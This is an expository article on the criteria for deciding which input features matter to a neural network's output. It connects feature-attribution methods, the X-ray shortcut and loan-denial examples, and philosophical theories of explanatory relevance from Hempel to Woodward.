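# Criteria for Which Input Features Are Relevant to a Neural Network's Output

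## What it means for an input feature to matter to an output

A neural network is a mathematical function whose many weights are learned from examples. It takes an input with many parts and returns an output. One network takes the pixels of a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. Another takes the entries on a loan application and returns a risk of default, and a language model takes a question with a few retrieved passages and returns an answer. In all these settings, people want to know which parts of the input made a difference to the output. Researchers have proposed many criteria for deciding that, and the criteria often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score the parts of an input, cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction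 was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

### Features, outputs and baselines

A network f takes an input x = (x1, ..., xd) and produces an output f(x). Each xi is a feature, a unit of the input to which someone ascribes relevance. In a table the features are the columns, but for other kinds of input the analyst has to choose the unit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls it ambiguous what counts as a feature in an image, and settles on the single pixel. Pixels are awkward units because they have no stable meaning from one image to the next, as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out. The same position may show collarbone in one X-ray and empty background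 in another. Patches of an image are a common alternative, and for text the unit may be a word, a sentence or a whole retrieved passage. The choice of unit can change which features count as relevant, since a watermark may matter a good deal to an output even though no single pixel of it does.

Whether a feature matters also depends on what counts as the output. A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score, so a change to the input can change the scores without changing the reported class. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which brings many explanation methods under one framework, also allows the model's loss to be the quantity explained. The loss measures how wrong the model is compared with the correct answer, so a feature matters to the loss if it makes the model more or less accurate. Changes in a generated answer are even harder to measure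 because text has no obvious numerical value. An analyst might measure the probability that the model assigns to the original wording, or check whether the answer still means the same thing after the input changes.

Relevance can also be local, meaning relevance to the output for one given input, or global, meaning relevance to the model's behaviour over all inputs. Suppose that one applicant in a hundred has a past bankruptcy and that the lender's model rejects nearly all of these people. The bankruptcy column then decides the output for them but has little effect on an average over all applicants. Local relevance helps explain a decision to a declined applicant, while global relevance helps a developer decide which columns are worth collecting.

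The obvious way to test whether a feature matters is to remove it and run the network again, which researchers call ablation. With text, one can sometimes delete a word. But a network with a fixed number of inputs cannot run with one missing, so ablation usually means replacing the feature's value with another. *Explaining by Removing* describes every method of this kind by how it removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it tracks, and how it summarizes the results. Summarizing is unavoidable because d features have 2^d subsets that one might remove, which is more than a million for 20 features.

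A baseline is a fixed value, or a whole reference input, that represents a feature's absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For object recognition, they suggest a black image, on which the network's prediction is neutral. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use all zeros for images of handwritten digits, because the background is zero, and the expected frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences. They advise asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Zero is not a safe default because it can be a meaningful value. In an income column, it describes a person with no income, and on an X-ray, a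 black patch looks like air.

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, each giving that feature's share in the output relative to a baseline x'. In most methods the numbers are meant to add up to f(x) − f(x'). If a model predicts a default risk of 0.9 for an applicant and 0.2 for the baseline applicant, the methods differ in how they divide the 0.7 difference among the features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a list of scores means little until its author states those assumptions.

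### Four questions that "relevant" runs together

Someone who calls a feature relevant to an output may be answering any of these:

- Would the output change if this feature changed? (sensitivity)
- Does this feature's present value help to fix the output? (sufficiency)
- Does the feature carry information about the real-world target, such as the disease or the default? (information)
- Did the network's computation draw on it? (use)

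The most literal reading of "matter" is sensitivity, meaning that the output changes when the feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues make this precise by asking how the network f behaves when feature j moves within a chosen distance of its current value, so the answer depends on that distance. A closely related reading is necessity, meaning that the output would not occur without the feature's current value.

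A sufficiency test holds some features fixed and checks whether the output stays the same however the others vary. One feature rarely determines an output alone, so the test usually concerns groups of features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023; XAI is short for explainable AI) counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal group whose values guarantee the prediction. A feature outside all such groups can take any value without affecting that guarantee. Suppose a lender approves anyone who passes at least two of three checks, and an applicant passes all three. Reversing any single check leaves the approval in place, so the approval is not sensitive to any one of them. But each check is still relevant by the sufficiency criterion, because it belongs to a pair of passes that guarantees approval.

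Information is a matter of the data and the world, and a feature can have plenty of it while the network ignores that feature entirely. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws the line with a bank's loan model. Some ways of computing attributions give credit to columns the model does not use, because those columns vary together with columns it does use. An applicant who then improved such a column would find the model's estimate unmoved. The paper's advice is to stay true to the model wherever the aim is to explain the model itself, which it takes to be the usual case. (The mismatch also runs the other way. A suppressor variable says nothing about the target and still improves prediction, by cancelling noise in another feature.)

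Use is the hardest of the four to define. Suppose one hidden unit in a network adds a feature to the running total and another subtracts it again. The feature always enters the computation but never affects the result. Sundararajan and colleagues would give it zero attribution under their principle of implementation invariance, which requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same attributions, however differently they compute that output. Their reason is that training can arrive at either set of weights by chance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) observes that one could equally define attributions that depend on the implementation. Invariance seems right for a person who only wants to predict outputs. It is less clearly right for an auditor who enforces a ban on consulting an applicant's religion, since a column that enters the computation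 and cancels out has, in one plain sense, been consulted.

### A mark on an X-ray

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of asking whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case in practice, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on these two sets combined. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) A network could also identify the source hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Any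 mark that reveals the hospital therefore carries information about pneumonia in these data, whether or not a given diagnosis model uses it.

There were signs that the models did use such a feature. A network that Zech and colleagues trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana, but we can't tell from this drop which feature was responsible. DeGrave and colleagues tested a specific feature. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on collections in which the positive and negative images came from different sources, then swapped the laterality markers, the small letters that show left or right, between a positive and a negative image. The marker more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The output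 was therefore sensitive to the marker, which predicted the label in those collections but would not reliably indicate COVID-19 elsewhere. This makes the marker a shortcut as Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) use the term in *DDxBasis*, meaning a cue that predicts the label in training but not the disease.

An experimenter can also plant the cue. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* added the word PNEUMONIA to the top-left corner of every abnormal X-ray before training. After training, erasing the word was enough to change an image's classification from abnormal to normal.

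Real disease findings on an X-ray are hard to change one at a time. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single finding to an X-ray, and the predictions for other findings also shifted in every current model they tested. They interpret this as shortcut learning, and some of it surely is. But radiologists who checked the edited images also saw enlarged hearts that the edits hadn't requested, in 35 to 50 percent of the images for most of the other findings. Part of the shift in the heart predictions may therefore be a correct response to unintended changes in the image.

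### A declined loan

In many places, rejected loan applicants who ask what counted have a legal right to some kind of answer, and lawmakers have to choose which of the same four questions it must address. In the United States, the lender must give its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on that duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to describe the "factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", which is the question of use. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal factor, the notice must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

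To choose the principal factors, a lender has to compare the applicant with other people, and the CFPB accepts more than one comparison. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Each average serves as a baseline. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 20 for payment history. If the people who just passed average 18 and 24, the applicant's larger shortfall is in income, by 8 points to 4. If all applicants average 22 and 36, the larger shortfall is in payment history, by 16 points to 12. The leading reason therefore changes with the baseline, even though the model and the application are the same.

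*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) used simulated applicants to measure how the choice of reference group affects the leading reason. Switching between two ways of picking the group changed the leading reason from late payments to revolving credit for 11 percent of applicants, and from revolving credit to late payments for 5 percent. This switch made more difference than replacing the fitted model with the true model behind the simulation.

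European law also relies on sensitivity. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the court's ruling that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the assessment used and how. It adds that telling her the extent to which different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. According to the judgment, which BAILII publishes, even a detailed description of every step in the computation would not be an adequate explanation, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible.

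An accurate account of which features a model relies on can still misinform a loan applicant. In the credit data of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), prior defaults influence the outcome through the loan grade, which is one of the model's inputs. A notice listing the model's top-scoring features would include the grade but omit the defaults.

### Two small networks

Real models are too large for anyone to know the right answer in advance, so it helps to try the criteria on networks small enough to work out by hand. The only nonlinear unit in the networks here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. For the input x = 2, the difference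 in output to explain is 1 with a baseline of 0 and zero with a baseline of 1.5.

Putting x1 + x2 in place of x gives the OR network,

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2),

which Shrikumar and colleagues drew to illustrate an output that has levelled off. Its companion is the AND network,

f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Each feature is 0 or 1, and the baseline is 0 for all of them. Both networks also have a third feature, x3, with weight zero, so it appears in neither formula.

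| x1 | x2 | x3 | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the OR network computes 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 − 0 = 1, and the AND network computes ReLU(1) = 1. Networks with other wirings give the same table. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues discuss a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, which can be written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). It matches the AND network on zeros and ones, even though it uses x1 and x2 in quite different ways. The formulas don't specify how often each of the eight possible inputs occurs, so a criterion that depends on frequencies also needs a distribution over those inputs.

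The test input for every criterion is (1, 1, 1). The OR network's output is overdetermined at this input because x1 and x2 are each enough to produce it, while the AND network's output requires both. For both networks, f is 1 at the test input and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0), so the difference to explain is the same.

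## Relevance in the philosophy of explanation

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes one fact relevant to explaining another. Several criteria for the relevance of input features are versions of their answers, and the OR network has the same structure as one of their standard puzzles. In *Introduction*, an overview of recent work, Behrens, Krämer and Roski (2024) call relevance the central question for any theory of explanation. They add that the classical theories were often criticized for not answering it properly, and that recent theories have turned to difference-making.

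### Hexed salt and birth control pills

Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) develops this idea for deductive explanations. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) illustrates it with a metal lid that is stuck on a glass jar and comes loose in warm water. The explanation is an argument whose conclusion is that the lid came loose. Its premises are general laws, such as the law that metal expands more than glass when heated, and particular facts about the lid and jar. Hempel requires the premises to be true and the argument to be valid. The argument must also need at least one of its laws, so that deleting that law would make it invalid.

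Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gives two arguments that meet these requirements but explain nothing. The first, which comes from Henry Kyburg, is that a sample of table salt dissolves in water because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all table salt under such a spell dissolves in water. The second is that John Jones avoided becoming pregnant last year because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man who does that avoids pregnancy. In both arguments, the premises are true (someone did mumble the spell, and Jones did take the pills) and the conclusion follows from them. But salt also dissolves without a spell, and men who take no pills do not become pregnant either.

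Hempel's test fails here because its result depends on the argument's wording. If we delete the premise about the spell, the conclusion no longer follows, but only because the argument's law is limited to hexed salt. With the broader law that all table salt dissolves in water, the conclusion follows without that premise. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, grants that technical devices can keep such cases out of deductive explanations. He thinks the problem is worse for statistical explanations, where Hempel required only that the premises make the outcome highly probable. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so by that standard the vitamin explains Jones's recovery, even though almost all colds clear up within a week anyway.

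Hempel also required maximal specificity. Suppose Jones takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers quickly, as most such patients do. If his doctors know that he has a resistant strain, from which few patients recover quickly, the explanation must mention the strain. The requirement forbids omitting facts that change the probability, but it still allows adding facts that don't, such as the spell and the vitamin. Salmon says that a minor amendment would exclude those too, but he thought Hempel was wrong to require high probability at all.

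High probability isn't necessary for an explanation either. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people with latent untreated syphilis, and only about 25 percent of them develop it. The right prediction for any one of these patients is therefore that paresis will not occur, but when it does, the untreated syphilis still explains it. Salmon credits the example to Michael Scriven and finds it quite telling.

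### Two rocks and one window

A theory can exclude the spell and still fail when two factors are each enough for the outcome. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) retells the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a window. Suzy throws harder, so her rock arrives first and breaks the glass, and Billy's then flies through the empty frame. This is called preemption, because one factor produces the outcome and another would have produced it otherwise. In the overdetermined version, the two rocks strike at the same instant, each hard enough to break the window alone.

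In both versions, the window would still have broken if only Suzy or only Billy had thrown. Yet most people say that Suzy, not Billy, broke the window in the preempted version, whereas in the overdetermined version the two throws have an equal claim to being a cause. The OR network at the input (1, 1, 1) matches the overdetermined version. A program that reads x1, and reads x2 only when x1 is 0, would return the same outputs as that network, but in that program x1 preempts x2.

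Hempel's requirements are too easy to meet in this case. Given the law that a window is broken shortly after someone throws a rock at it hard and accurately, we can deduce the broken window from either throw, including Billy's when it is preempted. Hempel likened causal claims with unstated background conditions to promissory notes, and this law arguably omits one such condition, that the glass is intact when the rock arrives. Adding it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the glass is either intact when Billy's rock arrives, in which case the rock breaks it, or already broken. Either way, Billy's throw entails that the window is broken by the time his rock has passed.

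### Salmon's comparison of probabilities

Salmon proposed to compare probabilities instead of asking for a high one. Within a class of cases A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome E when

P(E | A, C) ≠ P(E | A).

If A is the class of table salt samples placed in water, the probability of dissolving is 1 both for the whole class and for the hexed samples, so the spell is irrelevant. The pills are irrelevant for the same reason when A is the class of men.

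Factors that make the outcome less probable also satisfy the inequality. Papineau (1985) describes a narrower version of the view, on which one event explains another only if it raises the other's probability. Salmon starts his essay from that idea but calls the increase in probability "merely a pleasant by-product" of something more fundamental.

Two events can also be statistically relevant to each other because they share a cause. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but it does not explain the storm, since a drop in air pressure produces both. Suppose someone keeps records with an unreliable barometer for 200 days:

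| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with a storm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fell | fell | 90 | 72 | 0.8 |
| fell | steady | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| steady | fell | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| steady | steady | 90 | 9 | 0.1 |

Storms came on 90 of the 200 days (0.45) but on 73 of the 100 days when the reading fell (0.73), so the reading is relevant to storms. Once we take the pressure into account, however, the reading makes no difference, because the share of days with storms is 0.8 in both of the top rows and 0.1 in both of the bottom ones. The pressure screens off the reading from the storm. In general, D screens off C from E when P(E | A, C, D) = P(E | A, D), although C was relevant to E before we took D into account. The reading does not screen off the pressure, because on days when the reading fell, the share with storms was still either 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the pressure. According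 to Papineau (1978), Salmon held that one event causes another if the two are statistically associated and nothing screens off the association.

To explain an outcome on this view, one sorts the class A into homogeneous cells, meaning cells that no further factor can divide into parts with different probabilities. *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, Shalizi's review of Salmon's book, puts two combinations of factors in the same cell whenever they give the outcome the same probability. Suppose that the yearly chance of pregnancy is 0 for men, whether or not they take birth control pills, 0.05 for women on the pills and 0.8 for other women. The four combinations of sex and pill use form three cells, because both groups of men have the same probability. The pills are relevant only among women. An explanation of one person's case consists of the cells, their probabilities and the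 cell to which that person belongs.

The recipe divides the rock-throwing cases into two cells. The window has no chance of breaking if nobody throws, and it is certain to break if at least one person does. Suzy's throw is therefore relevant only among the windows at which Billy doesn't throw. This describes overdetermination reasonably well. But the probabilities are the same whether the rocks strike together or Suzy's gets there first, so we cannot tell from them that Suzy broke the window in the preempted version.

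Salmon's best-known answer, in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, added physical processes to the statistics. A continuous process runs from Suzy's hand to the breaking glass, and no such process connects Billy's throw to the break. Christopher Hitchcock objected in 1995 that this brings the old problem back. A cue ball with a smear of blue chalk carries the chalk to the collision, but the chalk is as irrelevant to the result as the spell was to the salt. Tracing a process can show whether a factor was present along the route to the outcome, which is close to the question of use in the X-ray and loan examples, but it can't show which properties of the factor mattered.

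Shalizi also points out that Salmon's notation doesn't distinguish the probability of E among cases where C happens to hold from the probability of E when someone brings C about. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand, for example, would not bring a storm. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt later rebuilt the partition with the second kind of probability. Shalizi reports that nearly everything carries over and that the new cells are usually a coarser version of the old ones.

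### Counterfactual dependence and INUS conditions

In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis analysed relevance in terms of what would have happened otherwise. An event E depends on an event C if both occurred and E would not have occurred without C. To judge this, we consider the possible situations without C that are most like the actual one. Lewis counted C as a cause of E if a chain of such dependences links them, and he later described explaining an event as giving information about its causal history. If someone casts a spell on salt and then puts it in water, the spell is irrelevant because the salt would have dissolved without it. The analysis also gives the right result for correlated effects of one cause. In McDonnell's example, the bang and the muzzle flash of a gun both depend on the firing, but neither depends on the other.

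The chains let Lewis deal with some kinds of preemption. Suppose Billy waits to see whether Suzy will throw, and puts his rock down when she does. Once her rock is in the air, Billy will not throw, so the break depends on the flight of her rock. The flight depends on her throw, so Suzy caused the break. But when both rocks are in the air until the moment of impact, the break doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight, because Billy's rock would have caused it anyway. Suzy's throw is then not a cause on Lewis's definition.

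One reply is to describe the outcome more precisely. The window would have broken without Suzy's throw, but a fraction of a second later, so its breaking at exactly that moment does depend on her throw. McDonnell takes this to show that what explains an event varies with how the event is described. But too many things affect the exact timing of an event. In Lewis's example, a poisoned man dies later than he would have because he had eaten dinner. If we describe the death precisely enough, it depends on the dinner, but few people would say that the dinner killed him. In 2000 Lewis replaced simple dependence with influence, the extent to which changing when and how one event occurs changes when and how another occurs.

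For a neural network, describing the outcome more finely may mean using the score instead of the reported class. This helps if removing one of two redundant features lowers the score without changing the class. It doesn't help with the OR network at (1, 1, 1), because its output stays at exactly 1.

Lewis set the overdetermined version aside because he had no firm opinion about it for a theory to match. The break does depend on the two throws taken together, since the window would have survived if neither rock had been thrown. Carolina Sartorio has developed a related idea for a case in which two people independently help to kill a third. One turns a trolley onto a side track that leads to the victim. The other, unaware of this, repairs the main track, which also leads to the victim. Neither action made a difference alone, and Sartorio suggests that the cause is the fact that one or the other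 of them acted. Behrens and colleagues report that she allows such either-or causes only where no individual cause is available. Otherwise "Suzy or Billy threw" would displace Suzy's throw as the cause in the preempted version.

J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) describes an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit, flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The short circuit was insufficient by itself, and the whole set was unnecessary because a dropped cigarette could also have burned the house down. Being salt, being in water and being under a spell are together sufficient for dissolving, but the first two are sufficient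 without the third, so the spell is not an INUS condition. The sufficient reasons that computer scientists compute for classifiers rest on the same idea of a sufficient set in which every member is needed.

In the rock-throwing example, each throw belongs to its own sufficient set, so both are INUS conditions. For a condition to be the cause of a particular event, Mackie also required that no sufficient set without it was present. This disqualifies both throws when the rocks strike together, and Mackie conceded in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974) that our ordinary concept of a cause doesn't deal well with such cases. In the preempted version, one can say that Billy's set was incomplete because the glass was no longer intact when his rock arrived. That gives the right answer, but it requires already knowing which rock broke the glass.

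Holger Andreas and Mario Günther propose a theory, which Behrens and colleagues summarize, in which a cause is an indispensable member of a set of actual conditions from which the effect follows. The inference must follow lawful paths forward from cause to effect. This separates genuine causes from preempted ones. But Andreas and Günther take the direction of those laws as given, so their theory no longer reduces causes to regularities.

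### Interventions and removal from a model

James Woodward (2000) ties relevance to control, holding that explanatory relationships are those that could in principle be used for "manipulation and control". His full theory is in *Making Things Happen* (2003), which Buijsman's *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022) quotes at length. An intervention changes a variable X without changing anything else that affects Y, except through X. X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An explanation needs a generalization that connects values of X with values of Y. The generalization must be at least approximately true, give the actual outcome for the actual value of X, and correctly give a different outcome for at least one other value.

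The argument about the hexed salt fails the last condition, because no change to the spell would change whether the salt dissolves. The condition also rules out explaining the weather by the barometer reading, since moving the needle does not change the weather. It also accounts for an asymmetry that was a problem for Hempel's theory. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Only the first deduction is explanatory, because changing the pole's height changes the shadow, but moving the shadow does not change the pole's height.

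Intervening on Suzy's throw alone does not save the window, so Woodward also holds other variables fixed. In the preempted version, Billy's rock never struck the glass. If we hold that fact fixed and stop Suzy from throwing, the window survives, so her throw was a cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Suzy's rock struck and stop Billy from throwing, the window still breaks, so his throw was not a cause. For rocks that strike together, Woodward also lets us set Billy's throw to a value it did not actually have, provided that this change alone would not have altered the outcome. If Billy does not throw, whether the window breaks depends on Suzy's throw, and vice versa, so both throws are causes. Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause formalizes this procedure.

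The verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. If it records only who threw and whether the window broke, the two versions look identical. Distinguishing them requires a variable for whether each rock struck the glass.

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens determines relevance by removal. He starts with a causal model, a set of true statements about laws and conditions that entails the outcome through steps that follow the actual causal process. We then remove statements one at a time for as long as the rest still entail the outcome. The statements we cannot remove describe what made a difference. If the model of the dissolving salt mentions the spell, we can remove it because the chemical laws and conditions still entail that the salt dissolves. We could not remove the spell from Hempel's argument only because its law was about hexed salt, and that law does not describe how salt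 dissolves.

Strevens also removes detail. A model might give the exact weight of Suzy's rock, but it would still entail the break if it gave only a minimum weight, so the exact weight was irrelevant. Removing too much detail would leave a statement like "something happened that breaks windows". Strevens therefore requires the model to stay cohesive, meaning the situations it covers must all involve the same kind of causal process.

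When the rocks strike together, we could remove either throw from a model that contains both, but not both throws, so which one survives depends on where we start. Strevens counts a factor as relevant if it survives in at least one such model, so both throws made a difference. In the preempted version, a model that traces the break to Billy's rock would have to state falsely that his rock hit the glass, so only Suzy's throw qualifies. Most people want these answers, but the procedure reaches them by assuming that we already know which causal process led to the break, which is what critics of Lewis and Mackie wanted explained.

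Some philosophers doubt that any one account of relevance will prevail. Josh Hunt, whose paper Behrens and colleagues also summarize, argues that scientific practice favours none of the many existing accounts. In his view, to call a fact relevant is to endorse norms about what may count as an answer to a "why" question.

### Applying the theories to neural networks

Theories of causation may not apply to neural networks at all. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a network is a mathematical function, and that only the computer running it contains causes and effects. Buijsman keeps Woodward's scheme but bases it on counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output could have been different if the input had been different. This loses the asymmetry of causation, because methods exist for finding the nearest input that would give a desired output, so the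 dependence seems to run both ways. Buijsman answers that any program implementing the network must process the input before producing the output. If a network is just a function, it can't contain preemption, since two functions with the same output for every input are the same function. Preemption could occur only in how a particular program carries out the computation.

Philosophers also disagree on whether the tools of explainable AI produce explanations. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, count Buijsman among the critics and Tim Räz among the more optimistic. In *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022), Räz proves that Salmon's homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A statistic T is any summary of the input X. It is sufficient for an outcome Y if, once we know T, we can learn nothing more about Y from the rest of X.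 A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps only the distinctions needed for sufficiency.

The equivalence can be shown by labeling each input with its cell in Salmon's partition. All inputs in a cell give Y the same probabilities, so the label is sufficient. Any other sufficient summary has to separate inputs that give Y different probabilities, so it already determines the cell, which makes the label minimal. In the pregnancy example, the label has three values: man, woman on the pills, and woman not on them. Shalizi had noticed this link in the 1990s, when he found that Salmon's construction matched one from research on complexity.

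Räz uses the equivalence to link Salmon's account to the information bottleneck, the theory that a network learns to compress its input while keeping what predicts the label. As Buijsman describes, the theory's proponents reported two phases of training, in which the network first stores more and more information about the input and then discards what doesn't help predict the label. If that is right, a trained network approximates Salmon's partition. But Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that networks built from ReLU units generally show no compression phase, and that networks can generalize well without one. Räz's theorem holds either way, but this finding makes its application to real networks much less certain.

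Applied in this way, the theorem concerns information about the label. To study the network itself, we can let Y be its output. The partition for the OR network then has two cells, one for inputs with x1 = x2 = 0 and one for all other inputs. Changing x3 never moves an input from one cell to the other. At (1, 1, 1), changing x1 or x2 alone doesn't either, so the partition gives the same result for them as for the two rocks.

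Buijsman's earlier paper applies Woodward's definition directly. An explanation of a network's output is a rule that approximately reproduces the network's outputs for the given input and for at least one other input that produces a different output. The relevant causes are those within the algorithm, regardless of the order of causes in the world. If a program calculates the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, the length of the shadow explains the program's answer, even though in the world the flagpole's height determines the length of the shadow.

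On this definition, a heat map that marks the relevant pixels of an image is not enough, because it doesn't show how those pixels affect the output. A single counterfactual is not enough either. "If the Earth had had a greater mass, the window would not have broken" may be true, since stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window, but it explains very little without the law of gravity. In Buijsman's example from image recognition, a network classified a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The shovel's colour made a difference, but we can't tell from this whether the network responds to yellow shovels, to certain pixels or to any picture that is mostly yellow.

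Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on how well people understand a system's decisions. People who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than people who got no explanation. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor that mattered but no better at predicting what the system would do next, possibly because each rule covered only one decision. The result gives some support to rules over cases alone, but it doesn't show that rules of the kind Buijsman wants would let people predict a network's behaviour.

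Redundant causes matter in practice when a lender has to explain a refusal. McDonnell imagines a system that rejects an applicant and gives a too-short employment contract as the reason. The system would have rejected the applicant anyway because of their ethnicity, a bias it learned from old data. The stated reason is true, but it hides the second cause and wrongly suggests that a longer contract would have led to approval. McDonnell recommends asking the contrastive question of why the system rejected the applicant rather than accepting them. The contract's length can't be the whole answer, because changing it would not have led to acceptance.

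However, the contrastive question won't always expose the bias. Suppose the same system also accepts anyone with savings above 50,000 euros. Then "With 50,001 euros in savings, you would have got the loan" truthfully answers the question about acceptance without mentioning the contract or the applicant's ethnicity. A general rule covering all three factors would reveal the discrimination, but the lender would have to look for it.

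## Relevance as statistical dependence in the data

Salmon's statistical relevance applies directly to a table of data. A column is relevant to a target Y if knowing its value changes the probabilities of Y. Tests of this kind check whether a feature carries information about the target, so they don't require a trained network. They need only a probability distribution over features and targets, or enough examples to estimate one. The target is usually the real-world label, but it can also be a network's output.

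### Strong and weak relevance

In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) asked which features a learning algorithm could do without. They found that the definitions of relevance then in use gave odd results on a small example with five binary features. X1, X2 and X3 are independent coin flips, X4 is the opposite of X2, and X5 is the opposite of X3. The target is the exclusive-or (XOR) of X1 and X2, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

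None of these columns is individually associated with the target, Y. Y is 1 in half of the cases whether X1 is 0 or 1, so the correlation between X1 and Y is zero, even though X1 and X2 together determine Y.

We can try to repair the test by asking what a feature adds to all the others. Let Si stand for every feature except Xi. John and colleagues call Xi strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur together,

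P(Y = y | Xi = xi, Si = si) ≠ P(Y = y | Si = si).

Given only the other four columns, the probability that Y = 1 is one half. Adding X1 determines Y, so X1 is strongly relevant. X2 and X4 are not strongly relevant, because each can be determined from the other, although a learner that lost both columns could only guess Y.

They therefore call a feature weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but satisfies the inequality when some smaller set of features replaces Si. X2 is weakly relevant because it determines Y when only X1 is known. X3 and X5 are irrelevant because they do not satisfy the inequality for any set.

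| Does the feature carry information about Y... | X1 | X2, X4 | X3, X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| by itself? | no | no | no |
| given all the other features? | yes | no | no |
| given some set of other features? | yes | yes | no |

A perfect copy of a feature behaves like X4. If a lender's table lists income once in euros and once in cents, each column makes the other redundant, so both are only weakly relevant, however well income predicts default. A less obvious case is a colour with four possible values, encoded as four columns of zeros and ones. Any one column can be worked out from the other three, so none is strongly relevant, even if colour alone determines the target.

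For the OR and AND networks, let Y be the network's output and let the eight inputs be equally likely. In both networks, x1 and x2 are strongly relevant and x3 is irrelevant. These classifications are global, since a feature needs to make a difference at only one input to count as relevant. At the test input (1, 1, 1), knowing that x2 = x3 = 1 already makes the OR network's output certain, so learning x1 adds nothing. For the AND network, learning that x1 = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from one half to one. The classifications also depend on the distribution. If x1 and x2 were equal in all the data, the two networks would give the same outputs on that data, and x1 and x2 would be only weakly relevant in both.

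Relevance in the data is also a poor guide to which features help a particular learning algorithm. John and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features that determines the label. Given a table of patients, it would choose the social security number, which is different for every patient and useless for diagnosing a new one. In one of their artificial datasets, a decision-tree learner wrongly built its tree around a feature that matched the label 75 percent of the time. Searching for features to drop reduced the learner's error from 18.8 percent to zero.

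### Unique, shared and synergistic information

Information theory replaces these yes-or-no judgments with amounts. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y on average, in bits. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the average reduction for someone who already knows Z.

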